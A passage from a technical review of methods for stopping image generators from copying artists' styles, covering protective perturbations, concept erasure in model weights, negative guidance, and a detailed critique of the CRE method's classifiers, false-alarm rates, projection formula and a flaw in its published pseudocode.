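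Tang, Krinsky and Bharati (2025) reduced the time needed to protect a picture to about 39 seconds with *StyleProtect*. They measured how strongly each of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 responded to artists' names and to words for objects, such as "dog". The middle layers responded more to style. Their method fine-tunes only the four layers where the two responses differed most and optimises the perturbation against them.

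On a measure of similarity to the artist's style, imitations scored 0.28 without protection, 0.23 with StyleProtect and 0.36 with Glaze. Taken literally, these scores mean that Glaze made the imitations more accurate, which contradicts the StyleGuard experiment. The measure may be too noisy to rank the tools, in which case StyleProtect's improvement of 0.05 is weak evidence that it works. StyleProtect had a larger effect on five animation styles, where it reduced similarity from 0.44 to 0.25.

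In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) concluded from a user study that people could easily bypass every protection then available, including tools with millions of downloads. StyleGuard is partly a response to that finding. But an artist can't update the copies of a picture that other people have already saved, and the tools for imitating it keep improving.

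New kinds of generator also require new perturbations. *Copying as Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) presents one for recent image editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext, which are multimodal diffusion transformers. The perturbation draws nearly all of the attention to the reference picture. Because attention weights add up to 1, this leaves little for the user's instruction, and the editor tends to return a copy of its input. The rate of successful edits fell from 81.4 to 24.0 per cent. Both benchmarks consist of pictures of people, so they don't show whether the method would stop someone from applying a painting's style to a new subject.

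Developers could support perturbation tools by modifying the model itself. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned part of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn protected pictures into a high-contrast pattern, then trained it to keep doing so if someone modifies the weights. The protection lasted through 20 rounds of retraining intended to remove it, whereas a simpler version failed after one. The model also reproduced ordinary pictures less accurately, which affects every user. Kang and colleagues describe the result as a delay, "not security", and tested only one perturbation tool.

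### Changing the model's weights

Erasing a concept from the weights requires access to the model but no cooperation from artists or users. ESD (2023), an early method, fine-tunes the model on a target that a frozen copy of the original provides. For a concept $c$, such as "Van Gogh", the target noise estimate is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)-\eta\left(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)\right)$$

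where $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights and $\eta$ the strength. This is classifier-free guidance with a negative scale. After training, the name "Van Gogh" pushes the image away from his style with no extra code at run time.

UCE (2024) avoids this training by calculating new weights for the key and value projections in cross-attention, using a formula that can handle several concepts at once. MACE (2024) combines a similar calculation with small trained adapters to erase many concepts together.

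All three methods define the concept in words. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a differently worded prompt can bring an erased concept back. Adding example pictures helps, but the model may then lose other things with a similar shape or setting, such as cameras when the target is guns. The paper's method, TICoE, trains on random blends of many descriptions, such as "gothic church" and "church tower", together with generated pictures of the concept at several scales. *Bi-Erasing* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2025) uses pictures of a harmless replacement alongside pictures of the unwanted concept. In its nudity experiment, the replacement pictures improved image quality, but the rate at which unwanted content got through rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

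Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, define the desired result with pairs of pictures. To erase Van Gogh's style, they started from 100 images in that style and made ten realistic versions of each, with the same content and layout. During training they add noise to the stylised latent $z^{\text{src}}$, giving $z_t=\alpha_t z^{\text{src}}+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise. They then work out which noise estimate would make the model recover the realistic latent $z^{\text{ref}}$ instead:

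$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

The model learns to produce this estimate both with and without a text prompt, so it can stop responding to an artist's name but still be able to generate the style. After ESD, a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in only 2 per cent of images from ordinary prompts, but a probe that uses no text recovered it in 60 per cent of cases. For MACE the figures were 4 and 72 per cent, and for VisualErase both were zero.

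The probe doesn't depend on the artist's name, so it is closer to the problem of reference pictures than a text prompt is. However, Xiang and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, so the probe doesn't test a generator that accepts pictures. Their method also needs a new set of pairs and another training run for each style, which is a disadvantage for an operator whose list changes often.

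### Safe Latent Diffusion

An operator can leave the weights alone and change the noise estimate at each denoising step. The simplest way is a negative prompt, which describes what the image should not contain. Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues introduced, is a more selective version. The operator writes a text $S$ that describes the unwanted concept. At each step the model makes three noise estimates: one without a prompt, one with the user's prompt $p$ and one with $S$. The method combines them as

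$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s_g\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma\right),\qquad \gamma=m\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right)$$

Without $\gamma$, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The term $\gamma$ subtracts the direction in which $S$ would move the image. The factor $m$ restricts the subtraction to those numbers in the latent where the user's prompt appears to lead towards the concept:

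$$m=\begin{cases}\min\left(1,\ s_S\,|d|\right) & \text{if } d<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } d=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S)$$

Here $s_S$ is the strength and $\lambda$ a threshold. (Schramowski and colleagues print a maximum instead of a minimum, but their text describes clipping values at 1, so the minimum is presumably what they meant.)

Suppose the estimates for one number in the latent are 0.10 without a prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.50 with $S$. With a guidance scale of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.60. In Safe Latent Diffusion, $d$ is −0.20, which is below a threshold of 0.01, and at a strength of 1,000 the factor $m$ reaches its limit of 1. So $\gamma$ is 0.40 and the result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.40) = −1.40, which means the guidance now pushes the number in the opposite direction. If the estimate with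 $S$ were 0.05 instead, $d$ would be 0.25, above the threshold, and the method would leave the result at 1.60.

A warm-up delays the correction for the first steps so that the composition can form, and a momentum term strengthens corrections that continue in the same direction from step to step. Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings, from a weak one with a warm-up of 15 steps to a maximum one with none. They tested these on 4,703 real users' prompts that tend to produce violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing images. Their classifiers flagged 39 per cent of Stable Diffusion's images as inappropriate without the correction, 29 per cent with the weak setting and 9 per cent with the maximum. The classifiers' false-positive rate was also about 9 per cent, so many of the images flagged at the maximum setting may have been harmless.

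### Why guidance needs a good description

Safe Latent Diffusion identifies the concept only through $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S)$. If the model has learned nothing about the words in $S$, that estimate will be close to the one without a prompt, so their difference and $\gamma$ will both be nearly zero. Raising $s_S$ doesn't help, because $m$ can't exceed 1.

"Van Gogh" works as a description because the training data contained many of his paintings with his name in the captions. For an illustrator absent from the training data, the operator would have to write something like "muted watercolour with thin ink outlines", which would also suppress similar work by other artists. If the generator accepts pictures, the operator could in principle replace $S$ with one of her paintings. But the difference between the two estimates would then include the painting's subject as well as its style, and the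 guidance would steer away from both.

*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) handles broad concepts by storing several text descriptions of each. It uses the description closest to the user's prompt for negative guidance, and applies no guidance of this kind if no description is close enough. A request to paint "image 1 in the style of image 2" would probably match none of them.

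### Adjusting the strength at each step

Negative guidance with a fixed strength distorts harmless images if it is too strong and misses determined attempts if it is too weak. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, estimate at every step how much of the unwanted concept is present. Their estimate uses the same three noise predictions:

$$C_t=\kappa_t\left(\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S)\rVert^2\right)$$

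where $\kappa_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The score is high when the user's prompt changes the prediction a good deal and the result is close to what $S$ would produce. The method combines the score for the current step with an average over earlier steps to give a total $C$.

If $C$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the prediction stays as it is. Otherwise the method makes the smallest change that would bring $C$ down to $\tau$. Writing $\Delta=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ for the direction of the concept, the corrected prediction is

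$$\epsilon^*=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)-a\,\frac{C-\tau}{k\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}\,\Delta$$

The constant $k$ sets the weight of the current step in $C$. With $a=1$, the correction is exactly the smallest sufficient change, but Choi and colleagues found that a larger value removed concepts more reliably. The correction grows in proportion to the excess over the threshold, so a prompt unrelated to the concept should produce almost the same image as before.

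In a test on Van Gogh's style, the defence reduced the share of images in which GPT-4o recognised the style from 80 to 10 per cent. For human raters, the share fell from 83.7 to 25.9 per cent. The raters had to choose among five artists, so guessing alone would give 20 per cent, and the human and GPT-4o results are closer than they look. In the same test, GPT-4o recognised the style of Kelly McKernan, a living artist, in 80 per cent of images without the defence and 5 per cent with it.

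The model had already learned both artists' names. Choi and colleagues list the dependence on a well-chosen negative prompt as a limitation. This dependence follows from the formula, because if the model has not learned what $S$ refers to, the two distances in $C_t$ are almost equal and the score stays near zero, even when the style is clearly visible in the image.

### Avoiding a set of pictures

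The Safe Denoiser needs no description at all. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, replace the text with a set of pictures to avoid. At any step a diffusion model in effect estimates the clean image that lies behind the noisy one. Call this estimate $D$. Suppose the training data divide into acceptable pictures and pictures to avoid, and let $u$ be the probability that the current noisy image came from one of the latter. Then $D$ is a mixture of the estimates for the two groups:

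$$D=(1-u)\,D_{\text{safe}}+u\,D_{\text{avoid}}$$

Solving for the estimate the operator wants gives

$$D_{\text{safe}}=D+\frac{u}{1-u}\left(D-D_{\text{avoid}}\right)$$

The correction is 0.25 times the difference when $u$ is 0.2 and nine times when $u$ is 0.9, so the method has little effect until the image starts to resemble something in the set.

The method can estimate $D_{\text{avoid}}$ by averaging over the set, but it has to approximate the weight $u/(1-u)$. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) explains that calculating the exact weight is impractical because it would require comparing the noisy image with most of the training data at every step. The method also assumes that acceptable images greatly outnumber the others, according to *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026).

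An illustrator without a well-known name could supply her own pictures for the set, but the formula measures closeness to whole pictures. If her pictures are harbour scenes, a generated picture of a duck in her style might not be close enough to any of them to trigger a strong correction. The method therefore looks better suited to preventing near-copies of particular works than to blocking a style.

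The timing of the guidance matters too. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) reports that a successor, Safety-Guided Flow, identifies a critical window of steps in which guidance should be active. The paper also warns that such corrections may be too weak in newer generators that need only a few steps.

### Checking the finished image or editing activations

A service can also run a classifier on the finished image. Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker that withholds images it classifies as inappropriate. This approach works the same way whether a concept came from the text, the reference picture or both. But it can only release or withhold an image, so it can't keep the hat in the CRE slides while removing the style.

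Representation editing, as in CRE and its predecessor ProtoRe, tries to do that. CRE works from an example picture, so it isn't limited, as text-based guidance is, by needing a name for the concept. However, each concept needs its own discriminator and choice of denoising steps. It is sensible to check the finished image as well, since this can catch cases where the discriminator missed the concept in the user's picture or the edit failed to remove it.

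### When other people hold the weights

CRE, Safe Latent Diffusion, Concept Removal Guidance, the Safe Denoiser and output checks all leave the generator's weights unchanged. They can therefore protect a hosted service, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without them. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for changing the weights instead.

Zheng and colleagues argue that earlier weight edits were incomplete because developers trained the edited model on noisy images that it would not itself produce. They instead have the edited model generate images during training, and at each step it learns to match what the original model would have done with a harmless prompt. The edit remains in place after release, but later fine-tuning can in principle bring an erased concept back, so they exclude fine-tuning from their threat model.

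Fine-tuning also reproduces a style more faithfully and consistently than a reference image does, according to Tang and colleagues. They compare a model given one Monet painting in its prompt with a model fine-tuned on several. They present example images but no measurements, and Stable Diffusion's original training data may well have included Monet's work, but the result is plausible because fine-tuning can draw on what several works have in common. Fine-tuning has also been used to copy the style of a working artist, the American illustrator Hollie Mengert. In 2022 someone fine-tuned a model on a small set of her works, and people shared close imitations of her style without crediting her.

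A block on reference pictures in a hosted service would not have prevented this, though it can stop the much larger group of people who would upload a painting to a website but would not train a model. Perturbation is the only one of these defences that an artist can use against models other people control, but its reliability is the most in doubt.

| Situation | Defence to start with | What remains exposed |
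|---|---|---|
| An artist who publishes work online | Perturb new pictures before posting them, and ask hosted services to block the style | Pictures already online, and imitators who can weaken the perturbation |
| A hosted service blocking a concept the model knows by name | Concept Removal Guidance, or a weight edit if the list rarely changes | Requests in which the concept comes from a reference picture |
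| A hosted service blocking a concept in users' reference pictures | CRE, with a check of the finished image | Concepts that both classifiers miss, and models that run elsewhere |
| A publisher of open weights | Filter the training data where possible, and erase concepts from the weights before release | Styles that users add by fine-tuning or with a reference picture |

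## Detecting protected material in the user's picture

CRE edits an image only if a discriminator has flagged the reference picture. Without this check, the service would have to remove every listed concept from every request, even when the user's picture contained nothing protected. Dong and colleagues warn that this would degrade harmless images, and that the damage would increase as the list got longer.

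The damage occurs because protected and harmless concepts share features. CRE subtracts the part of the attention output that matches the protected concept. Some earlier methods do the same to the value vectors in cross-attention. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, found that these earlier methods often harm related concepts because they don't separate the target from the visual structure it shares with those concepts.

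Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, measured how damage accumulates when edits are always on. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one after another, by changing its weights, then scored how well images generated from unrelated prompts matched the text. The score fell from 26.5 for the original model to 13.2 after 100 edits with the erasure method UCE, and a classifier no longer recognised any of the celebrities the model was supposed to keep. Each edit protects only a limited set of other concepts and slightly disturbs the rest. These disturbances can reinforce one another, and the number of pairs of edits that can interact grows with the square of the number of edits.

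Wu and colleagues' own method kept the score at 26.2, so this much damage is avoidable. Their experiment also permanently changed the weights, whereas CRE's edits last for one request. The experiment still supports the decision to leave an image alone unless there is a reason to edit it.

### How a flag switches on an edit

For each concept $k$, a discriminator $f_k$ gives the reference picture $r$ a score between 0 and 1. CRE rounds the score to the nearest whole number and uses it as a switch. If $R_k$ is the part of the attention output $A$ that matches concept $k$, the edited output is

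$$A' = A - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lfloor f_k(r)\rceil\, R_k$$

where $\lfloor\ \rceil$ means rounding. At a score of 0.7, CRE subtracts all of $R_k$, and at 0.4 it subtracts nothing. The threshold is therefore 0.5.

The formula assumes a separate discriminator for each concept, but in their style experiments Dong and colleagues used classifiers with five classes (the four styles and "Normal"). This can change which edits are switched on. If a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.45 for Van Gogh, 0.35 for Picasso and 0.20 for Normal, rounding switches on neither edit, even though the two protected styles have a combined probability of 0.80. A classifier that chooses one class also can't flag two concepts in the same picture, such as Mickey Mouse painted in Van Gogh's style.

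### Training a classifier from one picture per style

One picture is far too few to train a classifier in the usual way, so Dong and colleagues used Kosmos-G to generate more training images from it. They had ChatGPT write short prompts with one simple object and a simple background, such as "A cat on the mat", and selected 347 of them. Kosmos-G turned these into 3,470 plain images, then repainted them all in the style of each reference picture. The researchers screened the results by hand and kept 2,749 images for Van Gogh, 2,160 for Disney, 1,684 for pencil sketch and 1,641 for Picasso, rejecting more than half of the Picasso images.

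They also made images that stay closer to the reference picture. For some, they gave Kosmos-G the picture with a short instruction, such as putting its subject in a meadow with a hat on. For others, they started the generator partway through denoising, so that most of the original composition and colours remained. Each style class contains 1,600 images:

| Images | Source | What they have in common with the reference picture |
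|---|---|---|
| 800 | Plain images repainted in the style | Mainly the style |
| 400 | The reference picture with moderate changes | The style and much of the content |
| 399 | The reference picture with slight changes | Nearly everything |
| 1 | The reference picture itself | Everything |

The Normal class has 800 of the plain images and 800 ordinary portraits. Some of the style pictures also show people, so without the ordinary portraits the classifier could learn to treat any portrait as protected. This brings the total to 8,000 images. Dong and colleagues used them to fine-tune two pre-trained networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-base, for 50 passes through the data. Both reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images. They later used the same networks to score finished images.

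### What the training accuracy leaves open

The networks correctly label 100 per cent of the images they have already seen many times. A network can do this by memorising the images, so the result is not evidence that the classifier will recognise a new picture.

A useful test of the classifier needs other works by the same artist. If the reference picture is a Van Gogh portrait, for instance, the classifier may have learned the sitter's face or the colours of that canvas rather than his style, so the operator needs to know whether it also flags his wheat fields. Setting aside a random fifth of the 8,000 images would not help much, because half of each style class consists of versions of a single picture, and near-copies would end up in both the training and test sets.

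The style-removal experiments don't answer this question either, because their reference pictures were the same four used to train the classifiers. Dong and colleagues show a few examples of CRE detecting pictures that were blurred, cropped, overexposed or photographed with a phone. This suggests that small alterations won't prevent detection, but there are too few examples to estimate how often CRE detects altered pictures.

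The Normal class also contains no works by other artists. A Monet landscape looks like neither a plain Kosmos-G image nor an ordinary portrait, but the classifier has to put it in one of the five classes and may choose Van Gogh as the closest. An operator should add paintings and drawings by unlisted artists to the Normal class, especially artists whose work resembles something on the list.

### False alarms when protected styles are rare

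If a discriminator flags a harmless picture (a false alarm), CRE removes something from an image that needed no change. If it misses a protected picture, the generator copies the style as if there were no block.

Dong and colleagues tested for false alarms on the 158 photographs in DreamBench. ResNet-50 wrongly flagged 6 of them and ViT-base wrongly flagged 8, giving pass rates of 96.20 and 94.94 per cent. Dong and colleagues report no comparable rate for missed protected material.

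Low error rates like these can still cause many needless edits, because most uploads to a general service are probably harmless. Suppose the service receives a million requests with one picture each, and 1,000 of the pictures are in a protected style. At ResNet-50's error rate of 3.8 per cent, the other 999,000 requests lead to about 38,000 needless edits. Even if the classifier catches all 1,000 protected pictures, only about one edit in 39 is justified.

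The proportion depends heavily on the service and its list. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) found that about a quarter of a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts named at least one artist. Naming an artist isn't the same as uploading their work, and most of those artists would not be on a given service's list. Still, a long list on a service for illustrators could match far more than one request in 1,000. If a tenth of all requests matched, only about a quarter of the edits would be needless.

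Six errors in 158 pictures is a rate of 3.8 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 8 per cent. The range is wider still because DreamBench has several photographs of each subject, so the pictures are not independent. The pictures are also easy, with simple objects and backgrounds, whereas real users would upload drawings, posters and screenshots. Requests with two pictures have two chances of a false alarm, which raises the rate from 3.8 to about 7.5 per cent if the errors are independent.

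Longer lists have a similar effect. If each of $K$ separate discriminators has a false-alarm rate of $q$ and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them flags a harmless picture is

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

With $q$ at 0.1 per cent and 100 artists on the list, the total false-alarm rate is about 9.5 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, an operator would need a rate of about 0.01 per cent for each artist. To show that a single discriminator's rate is below even 0.1 per cent, the operator would have to test it on about 3,000 harmless pictures without one false alarm.

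### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If a needless edit costs $c_f$ and a miss costs $c_m$, the operator should edit when the probability of a protected style exceeds

$$\frac{c_f}{c_f+c_m}$$

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a needless edit are equally bad. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.05.

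This rule needs accurate probabilities, and the classifier's scores are not accurate for real traffic. Four fifths of its training images were in a protected style, compared with one picture in 1,000 in the example above. Suppose the scores are correct for the training mix, and the classifier gives a picture a 50% chance of being in one of the four protected styles. The training odds were four to one in favour of a protected style, so the picture must be evidence against one by a factor of four. In traffic where the odds start at 1 to 999, the same picture has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being protected. The operator should therefore set the threshold on a sample of real uploads, plus works by the listed artists that were held out of training.

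In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) illustrate why such a test must count both kinds of mistake. They showed nearly 40,000 paintings by 128 artists to six vision-language models. For each painting, they asked whether it was by its real painter, and then whether it was by another painter chosen at random. GPT-4.1-mini tended to answer no to both questions, and Pixtral-12B tended to answer yes to both, so GPT-4.1-mini would have looked excellent if asked only the second question, and Pixtral-12B if asked only the first. The two best models answered each question correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. These were mostly small models, and newer ones may do better, but a randomly chosen painter is easier to rule out than a close imitator.

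How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the service does next. *PixelART* (2026), which presents a system for splitting pictures into editable layers, recommends refusing inputs that match protected material. If a harmless picture triggers a refusal, the user gets nothing, while a needless CRE edit may leave a usable image. An operator could apply edits at moderate match scores and refuse only when the match is almost certain.

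### Recognising an artist's other works

An artist who asks for protection wants the block to cover all of her work, including pictures the classifier has never seen. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) tested this for 372 artists. They trained a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder, using 80 per cent of about 91,000 paintings. On the remaining paintings, it identified the right artist 72.8 per cent of the time from a single painting. A majority vote over all of an artist's test paintings identified 89.3 per cent of the artists. The lower figure is more relevant to uploads, because a user usually supplies one picture. Every artist in the dataset had at least 100 works, compared with one per style in CRE.

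Similar artists are much harder to tell apart. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) examined the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), a network meant to give pictures in similar styles similar vectors, using 1,645 works by 89 artists. For 20 of the artists, their own works were typically less similar to one another than to another artist's works. For example, works by the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan scored 0.289 with one another and 0.319 with those of his contemporary Ivan Shishkin. With only 10 to 27 works per artist, many of the individual cases are doubtful, but the overall rate of such cases was comparable in two larger collections.

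Frochte also tested whether CSD could tell if two works were by the same artist, using artists that played no part in tuning the method. A pair by one artist scored higher than a pair by two randomly chosen artists 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This fell to 71 per cent when the second artist was the one closest in style to the first. Correcting for crowded regions of the vector space raised it only to about 74 per cent. Three other image encoders had the same difficulty, so changing the encoder is unlikely to solve the problem. The lower figures are more realistic for an illustrator when many others work in a similar style.

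Confusion is more likely when the list of artists is longer or there are fewer examples of each artist's work. In one of the larger collections, the share of artists whose works were closer to another artist's than to one another rose from 4.7 per cent among 32 artists to 14.8 per cent among 128. Among 89 artists, the share was 27.5 per cent with ten works each and 11.9 per cent with all their works. Frochte could not measure smaller sets, but a single reference picture is presumably worse. The thresholds suggested for CSD, which treat a style as absent below 0.5 and present above 0.8, had never been validated.

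More synthetic training images may not make up for the lack of real works. Su and colleagues trained a network to identify which artist a prompt had named, using only the generated image. Increasing the number of training prompts from 150 to 1,350 improved its accuracy on artists it had trained on, but not on new ones. On Midjourney images generated from prompts naming new artists, it was right 17 per cent of the time, while CSD, without this training, was right 43 per cent of the time. The task differs from recognising a listed artist's unseen paintings, but the results show that such training can generalise poorly.

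A style shared by a group needs a different test from the style of a single artist. Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, classified 320 paintings into four art movements. Accuracy was 87 per cent when the classifier could compare a painting with others by the same artist and 77 per cent when it could not. For Surrealism, accuracy fell from 71 to 51 per cent, because the classifier had partly been recognising individual painters. An operator who lists a studio's house style should therefore test the discriminator on artists whose work it was not trained on. For a single artist, holding out whole works and every variation made from them is enough.

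### Adding an artist to the list

Adding a new style with Dong and colleagues' method requires a reference picture, 3,470 repainted images, each checked by hand, and another 799 variations. The operator must then train a new discriminator, or retrain the shared classifier with a sixth class and check that it still recognises the other styles. Kosmos-G must also reproduce the style reasonably well, or few of the images will be usable for training.

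Moayeri and colleagues' design is quicker to update because the image encoder stays fixed and retraining the small classifier takes only a few minutes. It needs more real works, but an artist who requests protection can often supply them. Frochte's results suggest asking for at least ten in each technique, since CSD gives much lower similarity scores to an oil and a watercolour by the same artist than to two of that artist's oils. The works should also vary in subject. The operator also needs works by the artist's closest colleagues to train the discriminator and measure how often it wrongly flags them.

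### An error in the published algorithm

Algorithm 2, the pseudocode for the complete method, contains a mistake that would disable blocking for every listed concept except the last. For each concept in turn, the algorithm generates an image with that concept's edit if the discriminator flags it, and an ordinary image otherwise. Each image replaces the previous one, so the user receives only the image generated for the last concept.

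Suppose the list of protected concepts is Disney, pencil sketch, Picasso and Van Gogh, and a user uploads a Picasso. When the algorithm checks for Picasso, it produces an edited image. The Van Gogh discriminator then detects nothing, so the algorithm generates an unedited image and overwrites the edited one. The algorithm therefore reliably protects only the last concept on the list. If a picture contains two listed concepts, the final image keeps at most one of the edits. The algorithm also generates a complete image for every concept on the list.

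The summed formula doesn't have this problem, because it applies all the flagged edits within one generation and an unflagged concept contributes zero. Dong and colleagues probably ran something closer to the formula than to the printed loop, because copying stayed low for all four styles when they tested them together, and the loop would have left three unprotected. An implementation of CRE should collect all the flags first and then generate a single image, applying each flagged concept's edit during that concept's denoising steps.

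## Removing the concept from the model's attention output

When a discriminator flags the user's picture, CRE subtracts $R_k$, the part of the attention output $A$ that matches protected concept $k$. The way CRE calculates $R_k$ determines how much of the style disappears and how much of the rest of the image is lost. CRE revises the calculation from ProtoRe, which deals with concepts introduced by a text prompt.

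### Subtracting a text prototype

ProtoRe starts from a text description of the unwanted concept. For a broad concept such as violence, Dong and colleagues collected prompts from social media that express it, encoded them with CLIP's text encoder, and used a clustering algorithm to find a vector at their centre. They call this vector the prototype. For a simple object such as a golf ball, they encoded its name.

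At each denoising step, a cross-attention layer computes its ordinary output $A$ from the user's prompt. ProtoRe then repeats the computation with the prototype in place of the prompt. The queries $Q$ still come from the developing image, but the keys and values come from the prototype. The result, $\hat A_k$, is roughly what the layer would add to this half-finished image if the user had asked for the unwanted concept and nothing else. ProtoRe subtracts it from the ordinary output:

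$$A' = A - \sum_k \sigma_k \hat A_k$$

The step size $\sigma_k$ sets the strength and is 1 by default.

Dong and colleagues tested ProtoRe on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ten kinds of object and 500 images of each. A classifier recognised the object in 83.8 per cent of images without ProtoRe and 9.5 per cent with it. Nearly all the failures were churches, which the classifier still recognised 85.2 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 1.1 per cent for the other nine objects. Dong and colleagues think the step size was too small for an object that fills most of the picture, and show sample images in which removal gets stronger as $\sigma$ increases.

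However, the default step already damaged other content. Recognition of the nine objects that ProtoRe should have left alone fell from 83.8 to 74.3 per cent on average, and to 56.6 per cent when the target was the tench, a fish. A larger $\sigma$ might have removed the churches, but it would probably have damaged other content more.

### Concepts that depend on one another

ProtoRe was a response to composable diffusion models, an earlier method that removes a concept by subtracting its noise prediction from the prediction for the rest of the prompt. If $x$ is the image, $c$ the user's prompt and $\tilde c$ the unwanted concept, the earlier method in effect assumes

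$$p(x \mid c, \text{not } \tilde c) \propto \frac{p(x)\,p(c \mid x)}{p(\tilde c \mid x)}$$

This assumes that the prompt and the unwanted concept are independent. That is reasonable for "a blonde girl" without "glasses", since a blonde girl may or may not wear glasses. It fails for "Mickey Mouse eats ice cream" without "Disney characters", because Mickey Mouse is a Disney character. The denominator should then be $p(\tilde c \mid c, x)$, which takes the prompt into account. Dong and colleagues call this dependent concept negation. In their example, the aim is to remove the mouse but keep the ice cream.

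This kind of dependence is normal when requests include reference pictures. If a user asks for "image 1 in the style of image 2" and image 2 is a protected painting, the request inherently overlaps with the protected concept.

ProtoRe's formula doesn't follow from the argument, which explains why the problem is hard. The subtracted term $\hat A_k$ depends on the prototype and the current image, so the user's prompt affects it only through its influence on the image at earlier steps. The evidence for ProtoRe is therefore empirical. On the same ten objects, composable diffusion models left the target recognisable in 25.6 per cent of images, while ProtoRe left it recognisable in 9.5 per cent.

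### CRE's steering vector and projection

CRE changes two things. It replaces the text prototype with an example picture of the concept, which passes through the same prompt encoder as the user's pictures. In the overview diagram in the CRE paper, the concept prompt consists of the words "the style of" followed by a Van Gogh painting. If $\tilde K_k$ and $\tilde V_k$ are the keys and values from this prompt, the steering vector is

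$$\tilde A_k = \mathrm{Softmax}\left(\frac{Q\tilde K_k^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\tilde V_k$$

Activation addition uses a vector computed in advance, but CRE's vector depends on $Q$ and so changes with the image. A patch of sky and a patch of face each get their own vector for "Van Gogh", and CRE recalculates both at every edited step.

The other change is in the subtraction. Dong and colleagues remove only the component of $A$ that lies along the steering vector, which is called its projection:

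$$R_k = \frac{A\cdot\tilde A_k}{\lVert\tilde A_k\rVert^2}\,\tilde A_k$$

To see the difference, suppose the output for one cell has just two numbers, $A = (3, 4)$, where the first represents the style and the second the subject. (Real outputs have hundreds of numbers, and they don't divide up so neatly.)

| Concept vector | After subtraction with $\sigma = 1$ | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |
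| (6, 0) | (−3, 4) | (0, 4) |

Subtracting the vector (2, 0) leaves some of the style behind. Subtracting (6, 0), which points the same way but is three times as long, overshoots and pushes the image towards the opposite of the style. Projection subtracts (3, 0) in both cases. For (2, 0), the dot product with $A$ is 6 and the squared length is 4, so CRE removes 1.5 times the vector. For (6, 0), these are 18 and 36, so it removes half the vector.

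ProtoRe would have given the right answer with a step size $\sigma$ of 1.5 in one case and 0.5 in the other. But the right value can differ for every cell, layer and denoising step. An operator has to fix $\sigma$ in advance, whereas projection in effect calculates the right value each time.

### Details that an implementation has to settle

The formula treats $A$ as a single vector, but a layer produces one vector for every cell of the image. Dong and colleagues define the editing function on vectors of length $d$, which suggests that CRE projects each cell separately. A programmer could easily flatten the layer's output into one long vector instead, which would give a different result. Suppose one cell is (3, 4), another is (0, 4), and both have the steering vector (2, 0). Separate projections turn both cells into (0, 4). A single projection over both cells subtracts 0.75 times the steering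 vector from each, giving (1.5, 4) and (−1.5, 4). This leaves half the style in the first cell and alters the second, which had no style to remove.

Projection also acts on cells that already point away from the style. If $A$ is (−3, 4), the dot product is negative, and subtracting $R_k$ moves the cell to (0, 4), which is closer to the style than before. CASteer, a later method for text-to-image models, avoids this by editing only when the dot product is positive. With a concept direction $f$ of length 1 and a strength $\beta$, its rule is

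$$A' = A - \beta\,\max(A\cdot f,\,0)\,f$$

At a strength of 1, this removes the component completely, as CRE does. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) refines CASteer and uses a strength of 2, which turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4). This matches the overshoot in the table, but here it is deliberate and proportional to the amount of the concept present. Raising the strength from 1.5 to 4 reduced recognition of erased styles from 38.2 to 1.7 per cent, and of styles meant to be kept from 99.0 to 93.3 per cent. Removing exactly the matching component may therefore be too weak for some styles, and CRE's formula has no setting to strengthen it.

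### Evidence for projection

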